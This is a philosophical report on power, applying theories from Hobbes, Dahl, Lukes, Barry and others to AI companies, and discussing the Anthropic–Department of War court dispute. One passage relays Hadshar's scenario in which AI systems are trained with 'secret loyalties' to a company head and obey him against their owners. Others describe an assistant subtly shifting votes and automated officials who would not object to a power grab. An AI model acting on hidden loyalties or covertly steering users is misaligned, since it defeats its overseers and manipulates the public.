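An evaluation measures a model that already exists, but its developer may soon have a much better one. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, and Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2. On a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Before Anthropic built each new model, it already had the capacity to do what that model would make possible, but testing the old model could not have shown this.

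Suppose a second company in the imaginary country has a data centre full of chips and a strong research team, but no working model. It can't yet do any work for customers, so a survey of present abilities might rank it very low. If one training run, the long computation that sets a model's weights, would give it agents as good as the leading firm's, that ranking would be a poor guide to what the company could do next year. A forecaster would need to know how long the run will take, how likely it is to succeed, and who could stop it by cutting off the electricity or the supply of chips.

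A company might also acquire the ability from a competitor. In distillation, developers use a stronger model's answers to build their own model. Anthropic reports that people often attempt this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and warns that they could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic can close a customer's account, but it can't switch off an ability the customer has already copied into another model. The opportunity that comes with access to Fable may therefore lead to a lasting capacity for independent power.

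Capacity is not yet power, just as Clara's talent will not entertain her guests tonight. But people may respond to capacity before it becomes power. Lukes describes how others adjust their behaviour to the reactions they expect from the powerful, and officials might do the same for a company they expect to become powerful. If they grant it favours now because they think it will run the ports in two years, it already has some power over them, at least while they believe its training run will succeed.

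Abilities can also decay until only a capacity is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often hold that keeping a skill takes practice. If machines replaced the country's dockers, the dockers would at first keep their general ability to run the ports and lack only the opportunity. A government that wanted to depend on them again could give them back the cranes. Twenty years later, most of them would have retired, and younger people would have only the capacity to learn the work. The dockers would lose the leverage of a strike as soon as the machines took over, and the country would find that leverage harder to restore each year.

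## Power, its resources, its exercise and luck

We can't see abilities directly, so we infer what people could do from what they do and what they have. Anna's recital is evidence that she can play the piano, and a firm's data centres are evidence that it can get a great deal of work done. Two fallacies come from mistaking this evidence for the power itself. The *exercise fallacy* is treating power as nothing but the occasions on which people use it. The *vehicle fallacy* is treating power as identical with the resources or structure that give rise to it, where a *resource* is something power rests on, such as money, chips, soldiers or votes. Morriss argued against both. They are tempting because researchers can count uses and resources but not abilities.

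### Power that nobody uses

Having power is different from using it. Anna still has the power to play the piano after she closes the lid. Parietti (2015) makes the same distinction in *On the Concept of Power*: we can observe the capacity to play music only when somebody plays, but having the capacity is not the same as playing.

Sometimes an agent shows its power by not acting. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) give the example of the United States under George W. Bush, which declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and stayed out of the International Criminal Court. A weaker country might have had to give in to pressure to join. They add that acting can be a sign of weakness, as when people under a repressive regime put up the slogans it expects.

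Lukes admits that the original 1974 text of his book dealt only with the exercise of power. He now defines power as an ability, which agents may or may not use.

### Dahl in New Haven

The best-known attempt to find power by looking at its use is Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of whether a small elite ran New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated proposals. They were different people in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed New Haven.

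A year later the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that some people have the power to stop a proposal from ever coming up. Suppose ministers in the imaginary country never propose a tax on the firm's AI agents because they expect the firm to respond by moving its data centres abroad. A researcher who measured power by counting victories in open disputes would find no dispute about the tax and so no victory for the firm. This method would underestimate the firm's power most when the firm had intimidated the ministers most thoroughly.

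An issue's absence from the agenda does not prove that somebody suppressed it. Lukes discussed the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin points out that Lukes assumed they could have had cleaner air without losing their jobs. If they could not, they may have kept quiet because they preferred the jobs. To tell whether the issue was suppressed, we would need to know what would have happened if someone had raised it.

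Baldwin also thinks the critics were unfair to Dahl. The ability to initiate or veto proposals was only one of six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and the book discusses how political myths and dominant values keep issues from arising. Dahl once calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence, so he did not think power had a single form.

Parietti distinguishes a definition of power from the conditions under which we can tell that someone has it. A researcher can therefore take victories as a sign of power without thinking that power consists of victories, and so without committing the exercise fallacy. This is a good defence of Dahl, but a weaker one of counting victories, because victories are a biased sign that misses people whom nobody dares to challenge.

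### Hobbes and the appeal of resources

Counting resources seems to avoid this problem, since a rich man has his money whether or not he spends it. Hobbes took this approach in *Leviathan* (1651), defining power as a person's present means to some future good. Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others are instruments for acquiring more, among which he listed riches, reputation, friends and good luck.

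The definition is attractive because power is about the future but we have to judge it now. Hobbes, as Lukes quotes him, thought that a person seeks power to assure "the way of his future desires". Someone who doesn't know what he will want next year has good reason to collect things that help with almost any goal. Carlsmith had similar things in mind when he counted money and computing technology as power.

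Resources also seem to explain more than abilities do. In a play by Molière, a doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive power". A chemist who identified the active ingredient would tell us more. Similarly, saying that a firm won because it had the power to win explains very little. We learn how it won if we are told that it owns the only data centres in the country. Lukes notes that such worries have led some social scientists to doubt that power is a useful concept. The sociologist Bruno Latour proposed abandoning it.

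A power is distinct from whatever explains it. Alcohol explains why whisky can make people drunk, and philosophers call the alcohol the "vehicle" of that power. We can weigh the alcohol, but it makes no sense to ask what the power weighs. The same amount of alcohol may also make one drinker very drunk and leave another sober.

Political resources can also stay the same while power changes. If the crews of a government's 500 tanks decide overnight not to obey it, the government still has the tanks but has lost the power to clear the streets. Two people can have the same power but rely on different resources. One politician may be able to block a law because she has a vote on the committee, and another because he can afford to bribe its chairman. If power were identical with resources, neither case would be possible.

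### Dowding's reply

In *Power, Capability and Ableness: The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy*, Keith Dowding argues that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if we measure the resources relationally, as he does with money. He concludes that strategic considerations are part of the essence of power.

A shareholder with 40% of a company can't win a vote against one other person who holds the remaining 60%. If sixty people hold 1% each instead, she needs only eleven of them on her side. To capture this difference, a record of her 40% must also include the other holdings and the voting rules.

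The rules affect who wins even when everyone has the same number of votes. Dowding cites studies of US state supreme courts which found that when judges vote in order of seniority, decisions go the way of the first voters more often than when they vote in reverse or random order. He suggests that we can identify an agent's resources with the rules of the game it is playing. On this view, a judge's resources include her place in the order as well as her vote.

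The same reply applies to the tanks. On Tuesday the government no longer has 500 tanks with obedient crews, so its relational resources have changed. Dowding could say something similar about whisky, since he notes that even a physical disposition holds only under certain conditions. An object's fragility, for example, depends on its temperature.

Morriss can accept nearly all of this. Even if we could calculate what each person could bring about from a complete list of everyone's resources and the rules, that would show only that power depends on resources, not that the two are the same. We also couldn't draw up the list without the idea of ability. The list would include the other shareholders' holdings but not the colour of their share certificates, because only the holdings affect what she can get the company to do.

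He can also point to skill. Two negotiators may have equal funds and equally good positions, yet the more skilled one may get a much better deal. Dowding could count skill as another resource. But if "resources" covers everything that affects what someone can do, the claim that power reduces to resources is little more than a decision about how to use the word, and it doesn't support measuring power by counting money or chips.

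Morriss therefore has the stronger argument about what power is. He and Dowding disagree less about how to measure it than Dowding's subtitle suggests, because both would reject counting one agent's possessions while ignoring everyone else's.

### Barry on getting what you want anyway

Resources and victories can both mislead us about power in another way, because people often get what they want without having done anything to bring it about. The political philosopher Brian Barry addressed this in an article called "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". Lukes and Haglund set out his definitions. *Luck* is "the probability of getting what you want without trying". *Decisiveness* is how much that probability increases if you try. An agent's *success*, the probability of getting what it wants when it does try, is therefore the sum of the two:

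Success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose the firm lobbies on a hundred proposed rules, and the government adopts the firm's preferred version of 80 of them. If the government would have adopted the same version in 70 of those cases without the lobbying, the firm's success is 80%, its luck is 70% and its decisiveness, the difference its lobbying made, is only 10 percentage points.

Luck in this sense need not involve chance. The government might have had excellent reasons of its own for all 70 decisions. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules, suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better name for Barry's "luck". It defines a voter as decisive if she gets the result she voted for and her vote was crucial to it, and proves that, under this definition, Barry's equation holds for any voting rule of the usual kind and any probabilities of how people will vote.

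A clumsy lobbyist can put officials off a rule they were about to adopt, whereas under the voting rules in that paper an extra vote in favour can never defeat a proposal. Barry's decisiveness is the net effect of lobbying, so the firm's 10 points might come from winning 15 cases it would otherwise have lost and losing 5 it would otherwise have won.

Nobody can observe the 70% either, because it concerns what would have happened if the firm had not lobbied. A researcher might estimate it from similar rules on which the firm stayed silent. But if the firm saves its efforts for rules it expects to lose without lobbying, it would win more often on the rules it ignores, and the estimate of its luck would be too high. The success rate is easier to observe, but a firm could raise it to 100% by asking only for what the ministry had already decided to do.

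### Why decisiveness is not yet power

Low decisiveness does not prove that an agent has little power. Suppose a committee of four can pass a proposal only if everyone agrees, and each member is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others. Any member can stop a proposal, even one that all the others support. But her vote against it is decisive only one time in eight, when the other three all vote yes. The rest of the time, somebody else would have blocked it anyway. She has little power to get a proposal passed, however, because any of the others can block it.

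Barry therefore defined power by the range of situations in which someone would be decisive. An actor has more power, he wrote, "the more opposition he can overcome". On this view, if Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

Dowding measures an actor's power more exactly by holding everything about the world fixed except other actors' preferences, and asking how likely the actor would be to get what it wants if it acted. Decisiveness and luck change when other people's preferences change, but power does not. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) notes that standard voting-power indices also measure the chance of being decisive under certain assumptions about other people's preferences.

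Suppose the imaginary country has a second AI company whose record under a friendly government is the same as the firm's, and voters then elect a hostile government.

| | Wins if it lobbies | Wins if it doesn't | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, friendly government | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Second company, friendly government | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Firm, hostile government | 75% | 10% | 65 points |
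| Second company, hostile government | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

The firm could have overcome a hostile government all along, while the second company was lucky. Their records under the friendly government would not have shown this difference. After the election, the firm's success rate falls slightly, even though its decisiveness rises from 10 points to 65. Lukes drew the same distinction between a context-bound ability, which grows as obstacles disappear, and an ability that would overcome them.

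### Systematic luck

Dowding adds that some groups are lucky because of how their society works. He calls this *systematic luck*, and his main example is capitalists. Governments that face elections every few years can't risk the upheaval of moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists keep an economic system that suits them without having to defend it. He also warns against the "blame fallacy" of inferring that if some people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them. In a later reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, he traces powerlessness partly to groups' difficulty in acting together.

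Lukes and Haglund agree that we must show that power is at work, not assume it. But they think "luck" is the wrong word for an advantage that lasts for generations, because it makes a political arrangement look like fate. Capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on their business, since their investment decisions affect whether governments win elections. Political choices also affect how much power capitalists have, as one can see by comparing the Scandinavian welfare states with other capitalist countries.

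Dowding himself says that politicians may hold back partly for fear that businessmen will intervene. This exposes a gap in Barry's definition of luck. To find out what the firm would get "without trying", we imagine that it does nothing, but we leave in place its ability to do something. Suppose that officials adopt the firm's preferred rule in 70% of cases when it stays silent, but would adopt it in only 40% if they knew that it could not retaliate. Then 30 of the 70 points come from the firm's ability to act, and we can divide its success rate into three parts:

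80% = 40% (officials agree anyway) + 30 points (they fear the firm) + 10 points (it lobbies)

If we attribute the middle part to luck, we repeat the exercise fallacy of treating a power as absent whenever its owner does not use it. Only the 40% is luck in the relevant sense. Dowding's own test gives the same result. He writes that if capitalists are systematically lucky but not powerful, they will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests.

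Another limit of Barry's approach is that it counts only outcomes an agent wants. Lukes and Haglund point out that investors may unintentionally put people they have never heard of out of work. They regard this as an exercise of power, though it would not appear in a record of how often the investors got what they wanted. Such effects could matter a great deal to the argument that AI will concentrate power, because a firm that makes half a country's workers redundant has changed their lives whether or not it wanted anything from them.

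### Lobbying wins, market value and chips

An AI firm's power is distinct from its victories over regulators, its market value and the number of chips it owns. People often cite these when they try to judge that power, and each provides some evidence.

A firm that wins a lobbying campaign may have changed the government's decision, or the government may already have shared its aims, for example because both wanted more data centres. A better test of the firm's power would be a dispute in which the government had strong reasons to refuse and other powerful groups also opposed the firm. Even a defeat can be hard to interpret, because the firm may not have thought the issue worth much effort.

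Power also depends on opportunity costs, meaning what people have to give up to get their way. Dahl praised the economist John Harsanyi's work for bringing out their importance as a dimension of influence, and Baldwin is puzzled that neither edition of Lukes's book mentions Harsanyi. A firm that can change a law with a telephone call has more power over the law than one that must spend a year's profits to do it, even though both would score the same in a count of victories.

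Market value is the price investors put on a share of the firm's future profits. It can double in a month because investors have become more hopeful, even if the firm has gained no new machines, customers or allies. Some of those expected profits may depend on luck in Barry's sense, such as a tax break the government would have granted anyway. A high share price is also a resource, since the firm can issue new shares and use them to buy a competitor. But most of the value belongs to the shareholders, and the managers can't spend it like cash.

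Chips are a resource, and what a firm can do with them depends on what others have. A hundred thousand chips might give it a commanding lead if its nearest rival had ten thousand, but no lead if several rivals had a million each. The firm also needs electricity, engineers and permission to run them. A firm's share of the world's chips, which Stead and Hobbs cite for the largest technology companies, reflects other firms' holdings, as Dowding recommends, but not whether a government could cut off the firm's electricity.

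In the imaginary country, the firm could have all the chips, a record of victories and the highest market value in the world, and the government might still be able to close the firm's data centres in an afternoon. If the government has never wanted to, we can't infer from the firm's record whether it could resist. We would need to know who would carry out the order, what the firm could do to stop them, and how long the country could manage without the firm's agents.

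## Liberty, legal power and dominion

In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. A man in chains lacks liberty because the chains are outside him. A man kept in bed by illness is also unable to leave, but because the obstacle is in his own body, Hobbes thought he lacked "the power to move" rather than liberty.

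In this report, *liberty* means not being prevented or forbidden by other people. If the wind blows a door shut and locks a man in a room, he loses an opportunity but not his liberty. Hobbes used the word more broadly. He counted natural obstacles as well as human ones as limits on liberty, and thought that even a river lacks liberty while its banks hold it in. Later writers often count only the limits that people impose on one another.

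Preventing someone from doing something also takes away the specific ability to do it. A man in chains may be a good walker, but he can't walk while chained. Forbidding him to walk, however, may leave him able to do so. Hobbes called laws "artificial chains", which hold people because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult.

Ability and liberty can therefore come apart in both directions, as when someone wants to cross a public square:

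| | Free to cross | Not free to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Able to cross | A healthy woman on an ordinary day | A healthy woman whom a court has banned from the square, when no police are there to stop her |
| Unable to cross | A paralysed man whom nobody would stop | A paralysed man under the same ban |

If the court lifted its ban, the second man would be at liberty to cross but still unable to. If he were cured while the ban remained, he could cross, but only by defying the court. Some people doubt that the first man is free in any sense worth having, since he can't cross either. The usual answer is that he is free because nobody would stop him if he were well and tried to cross.

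### Cohen on money and freedom

Poverty is harder to classify than paralysis. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that a man too poor to use his legal rights still has the liberty they confer, even if it is worth nothing to him. John Rawls similarly thought that poverty reduces the "worth of liberty" but not liberty itself. Both wanted governments to relieve poverty, but they classed it as a lack of ability, like illness, rather than a lack of liberty, like imprisonment.

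G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, set out the reasoning behind this view:

1. Interference by other people, or exposure to it, takes away freedom. Lack of means does not.
2. Someone without money lacks means but is not thereby exposed to interference.
3. So lack of money is not lack of freedom.

Cohen accepted the first premise for the sake of argument and denied the second. He imagined a healthy woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is physically capable of boarding the train, but the staff would remove her. He added that an airline blocks a passenger without a ticket just as the state blocks one without a passport. Owners have a right to keep others from using their property, and people can get permission to use it by paying them.

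One can reply that nobody is free to board without a ticket, so rich and poor have the same liberty and differ only in their means of using it. Cohen answered that a rich woman is free to board by paying, whereas the rule means that the poor woman can't board at all. Another critic, Jonathan Wolff, objected that what Cohen said about freedom does not hold for liberty. But if liberty means not being prevented or forbidden by others, Cohen's point does hold for liberty, because the staff would prevent the poor woman from boarding.

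Cohen's argument is convincing for trains, which a person could use if nobody stopped her. It is weaker for services that consist of somebody's work. A patient who can't pay a surgeon may face no barrier. The surgeon just doesn't operate, and it would be odd to call that interference. Automation could make cases like hers more like the train. If a machine could perform the operation and its owner locked out patients who couldn't pay, they would lack liberty for the same reason as the woman at the station.

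The distinction between liberty and ability still holds despite Cohen's challenge, because a paralysed woman with a ticket has a different problem from a healthy woman without one. But we can't count all of a person's resources as abilities. Money differs from strength because much of its use is to remove barriers that other people, backed by the state, would otherwise keep in place.

### Hohfeld's liberties and legal powers

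Lawyers use both "liberty" and "power" in a narrower way. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing in 1913, complained that judges used the single word "right" for several different legal relations. Two of them matter here:

- **Liberty**, which Hohfeld called "privilege". A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. I have a liberty to walk in a public park.
- **Legal power.** A person has a legal power if she can change somebody's rights and duties by her own act, as when she sells a car, makes a will or releases a debtor.

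Someone can have a legal power without the liberty to use it. Suppose a company has told its sales manager never to give discounts above 10%. If he signs a contract giving a 20% discount to a customer who doesn't know about the limit, the contract may well bind the company. If it does, he had the legal power to make the sale, even though he had a duty to his employer not to make it.

Neither a liberty nor a legal power guarantees that its holder can get anything done. Cohen mentions people who are legally allowed into a restaurant but kept out by racist vigilantes. They have a liberty in Hohfeld's sense, since they have no duty to stay away. The vigilantes have effective power over who enters, though they have no legal right to that power. Similarly, a judge may order a gang to leave a house it has seized. Her order changes the gang's legal duties at once, but if the police are afraid to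 go there, the gang stays. Hobbes thought it absurd to expect laws to protect anyone "without a sword in the hands of a man, or men".

English uses "power" for both legal authority and power in fact, which Hobbes's Latin distinguished as *potestas* and *potentia*. In the imaginary country, "the government has the power to close the firm's data centres" could mean that the law permits it or that the data centres would close if a minister gave the order. A lawyer could check the first claim by reading the statute, but to check the second we would need to know what the soldiers would do.

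Where officials, banks and soldiers obey an order because it is lawful, a legal power is among the most valuable resources. A minister with no money and no troops of her own can close a port by signing an order. Someone who takes over her office gains that resource, so a coup leader may go to great trouble to have a court or parliament confirm him.

### Dominion by right and in fact

*Dominion* is settled rule over a thing, a territory or people, held by recognised right or in fact. A robber who controls a bank for an afternoon has power over everyone inside, but he doesn't have dominion because his control isn't settled.

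Hobbes distinguished "paternal" dominion, which a parent has over a child, from "despotic" dominion, which a conqueror has over the people he defeats. In his view, neither rests on strength alone. The conqueror acquires dominion when the defeated agree to obey him in return for their lives and bodily liberty. If he keeps a prisoner in bonds, he has the prisoner in his power but has no dominion over him, because the prisoner has agreed to nothing and so may escape by any means he can.

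Hobbes took a broad view of what counts as agreement. He thought people can act freely out of fear, as when a man throws his goods overboard to keep his ship from sinking, so a promise made to a conqueror at sword point still binds. Most people today would say that such a promise gives the conqueror no right to rule. But he might still rule for forty years, collecting taxes and appointing judges, so it is useful to be able to say he has dominion in fact without granting that he has it by right.

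A ruler can also keep the right to rule after losing control. Hobbes argued that a king captured by an enemy keeps his right, and that his subjects must obey the magistrates he appointed, who govern in his name. But Hobbes did not think this right could outlast power indefinitely, because subjects are obliged to obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

Authors use "dominion" in different senses. For Hobbes it is a right. In Roman law *dominium* meant ownership. In the King James Bible, God gives mankind dominion over the fish and the birds, where the word means something closer to rule. Others use it as a synonym for domination, in which a person is subject to someone else's unchecked or illegitimate power. A claim that AI will give a few people "dominion" over the rest may therefore mean that those few will own everything, that others will accept their authority, or only that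 nobody will be able to remove them from power.

Ownership of an AI system is a form of dominion by right. The owner may sell the system, license it, delete it or exclude others from it. These rights don't ensure that the owner can steer the system, meaning get it to act as the owner wants. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, gives an example in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The head of an AI company has its systems build "secret loyalties" to him into their successors, which the company then supplies to the government. The government might own every copy and have full legal authority over them, but at a critical moment the systems would follow him. Someone can also steer a system without owning it. A thief who copies a model's weights may get excellent work out of it until he is caught.

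### Elections that no longer decide

In the same interview, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people know and believe.

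The voters in this story are still at liberty to vote, because nobody stops or forbids them. They also still have a legal power in Hohfeld's sense, because their votes together turn a candidate into a president, with all the rights and duties of that office. A constitutional lawyer might find no difference between this country and today's. But the voters have lost the power to affect the decisions that matter. Hadshar compares them to voters in Russia, where elections take place without democratic government.

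She adds that people go along with the arrangement because they are getting rich. So perhaps they could still change course but don't want to. We can check this with Dowding's test for power, which changes what people want and keeps everything else the same. Suppose most voters came to favour breaking up the technology companies. If a new party could stand on that promise, win, and carry it out, the voters had the power all along but weren't using it. If the selection systems would screen out every such candidate, or the president's orders would have no effect, the voters had already lost that power while they were still content. Hadshar evidently means the second.

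These voters resemble Hobbes's captive king, except that the king's own magistrates govern in his absence, while the people who govern in the voters' name answer to somebody else. The voters' surviving right may still be worth something, because it gives officials and soldiers a reason to take their side, as loyal subjects might help a captive king escape. That reason would matter less if AI systems had replaced the officials and soldiers. Hadshar lists automating government staff who might have objected as one way a power grab could succeed.

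### Anthropic and the Department of War

In Hadshar's story, a right outlasts the power that used to go with it. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government has called the Department of Defense since 2025, began over what Anthropic would permit the department to do with its model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

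Whether Claude could have served the prohibited uses was in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a claim about ability when he told the department that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake might be. Anthropic had partly the opposite worry about surveillance, which was that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address.

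At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company.

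"Veto power" might mean the legal power to grant or withhold permission, or the ability to stop the department from using Claude as it liked. Anthropic had the first, but two courts gave different accounts of whether it had the second. The district court called the terms "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, could not directly see what the department did with Claude, and had no backdoor into its model once it was in the department's systems. On that account, the department lacked permission for the two uses, but Anthropic could not have blocked them.

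MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered not only the contract but also restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude, which had kept it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". The district court had considered refusals at one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

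Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate control before delivery from control after it. A supplier with no access to a model after delivery may still decide beforehand what the next version will refuse to do. The department could break a contract whenever it chose, but it could not as easily retrain a model, which helps explain why it cared about a limit that Anthropic could not enforce from a distance. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's refusal created uncertainty about how the military could use Claude and risked disabling its systems during operations.

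The courts also had to decide what legal powers the government had. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the procurement statute he relied on. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against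 an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Federal agencies had followed the President's order for months before Lin found it unlawful. If she was right, the government had the effective power to exclude Anthropic from federal work without the legal power to do so in that way. Her ruling did not put Claude back into the department's systems, because the other designation still stood, and Anthropic had no means of making the department a customer again. The department could shut Anthropic out, which the company's executives said would cost it billions of dollars, but that had not been enough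 to make Anthropic agree in the negotiations.

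## Power over other people, and domination

Whether the Department of War had power over Anthropic depends on what counts as power. It did if the ability to harm someone is enough. If power requires being able to change what the other party does, the answer varies by issue, since the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the last two.

### Dahl's formula

Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defined power as one person's ability to change what another does. If a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, they will all do so, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where most cars usually go straight does have power over the drivers.

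Dahl measured the amount of power, M, by subtracting one probability from another:

M = P(B does X if A acts) − P(B does X if A does not act)

In his example, a student called Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change that chance, so the request gives the professor no power over Jones's reading (M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0). If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M can also be negative. Suppose a boy always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn, but would have stayed at home without the request. The father's M is then −1.

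A score means little unless we say what it covers. The professor's power rests on his right to fail students, which Dahl calls its *base*. His threat to fail Jones is the *means*, and Jones's holiday reading is the *scope*. Dahl also required A to act before B responds. If everyone in a company follows the policies its president announces, but he got each policy from the head of sales, we should suspect that the head of sales runs the company.

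Dahl's formula shares the weaknesses of Barry's decisiveness, which relies on the same kind of subtraction. If a keener student has a 95% chance of reading the book anyway and the threat raises this to 99%, M is only 0.04, although the professor could fail her just as easily as Jones. M is also low for students who fear the professor so much that they read the book before he threatens them. According to Baldwin, Dahl revised his definition in 1976 so that it depends on whether A's preferences, rather than A's actions, change B's behaviour. The revised definition more easily covers people who obey without waiting for an order.

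### Suppressed issues and shaped wishes

Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl's study of New Haven missed people who keep proposals off the agenda. Keeping proposals off the agenda became known as the "second face" of power, the first being winning open disputes. But Dahl's formula can cover both. Suppose ministers in the imaginary country are 90% likely to shelve a tax on AI agents if the firm hints that it might move its data centres abroad, and 30% likely otherwise. The hint then gives the firm a power of 0.6 over the ministers on this issue, the difference between the two probabilities. Bachrach and Baratz were criticising Dahl's method in New Haven and, as Baldwin points out, never cited the 1957 article.

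AI systems can affect an agenda without anyone making a threat. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) mention systems that determine which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. An investigator who has time for twenty files may never read the two-hundredth. Tumin and Edelmann think that AI systems acting on forecasts create a fourth face of power, but this example fits the second face well.

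Steven Lukes added a third face of power in 1974. People with power may shape what others want, so that no conflict arises. The people they influence may then have no grievance at all, unlike people whose grievances are suppressed, who would raise them if they could.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) cites work by Jakesch and colleagues which found that people's beliefs changed after they wrote with the help of a politically opinionated language model. Lazar adds that a tiny influence on each person can have a large effect on an evenly divided electorate.

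Suppose ten million people vote on the tax, and each is as likely to vote yes as no. They all use the firm's assistant, which describes the tax a little unfavourably and so raises each person's chance of voting no from 50% to 50.2%. On Dahl's measure, the firm's power over any one voter is 0.002. But the firm can expect 40,000 more no votes than yes votes, and if people vote independently, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of even 15,000. The tax's chance of defeat therefore rises from one half to near certainty, so the firm's power over the result is about 0.5 on the same measure. Real voters influence one another and are seldom so evenly balanced, so the effect on a real vote would usually be smaller.

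Nobody in this story has lost an argument or failed to get the tax onto the ballot, and the voters would say they voted as they wished. To detect the firm's power, we would need to know how they would have voted without its assistant. A researcher could find out by giving some people a neutral assistant and comparing how the two groups vote. This is much harder with wishes absorbed over a lifetime, because there is no comparison group of people who grew up without influences.

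Influence of this kind isn't always bad. If the assistant had changed people's minds with accurate evidence, Lazar would still call that an exercise of power. In 1974 Lukes made harm to the other person's interests part of the definition of power. Baldwin reports that Lukes dropped this requirement in 2005, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting as cases where power need not harm the people subject to it. Lukes conceded that he had been describing domination, which is only one kind of power.

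### Is power-over a kind of power-to?

Power-over might be a kind of power-to. An officer with power over his soldiers has the power to make them march, so one could say that his power-over is just power-to where the outcomes are other people's actions. In 2012 Pamela Pansardi argued against treating the two as distinct concepts, and Morriss replied that they are distinct.

One reason to side with Morriss is that we can affect people without having power over them. A heckler may be able to make a minister lose her temper, but it would be odd to say that he has power over her. Someone who wants a single concept of power can answer that the heckler does have power over her, but only of a very narrow scope.

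Even if power over others is a kind of power to do things, a person can gain more power to do things without gaining more power over others, just as a farmer can buy more animals without buying any cows. An argument that AI will increase some people's power to do things therefore doesn't by itself show that it will increase their power over others.

*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) describes two rival conceptions of social power. One reduces all social power to power over others, while the other starts from the power to bring about outcomes and treats power-over as a case of it. The paper's full title also lists power-with and power-despite. *Partners and Patients* (Kolodny 2023) describes Abizadeh's proposal as a "four-place 'grammar'" in which an agent has the power to bring about a type of outcome, with the assistance of some people and despite others. For example, the firm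 might be able to build a data centre with the electricity company's help, despite the nearest town's opposition.

Power-despite, the power to get one's way against resistance, differs from power-over. A woman who publishes her memoirs despite her brother's objections gets her way against him, but he may go on living exactly as before. Unlike Weber's definition, Abizadeh's formula separates those who help an agent from those who resist it, so we can say whose resistance the agent could overcome and whose help it would need.

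Resistance matters to concentration because power over a contested outcome can't grow for everyone. A cure for a disease can increase a whole population's power-to. But if the firm and the government disagree about the tax, at most one of them can have the power to get its way whatever the other does.

People also often resist by refusing to help. In Abizadeh's terms, a firm that has replaced its dockers with machines no longer needs their assistance, so they can resist only by standing in its way. They could block the gates, but the police can clear a road more easily than they can force people to work.

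### A master who never interferes

Power can serve good or evil, but *The four dimensions of power* (2020) notes that people tend to equate it with its malign form. That form, *domination*, is subjection to unchecked or illegitimate power, and people can suffer it even if nobody ever uses that power.

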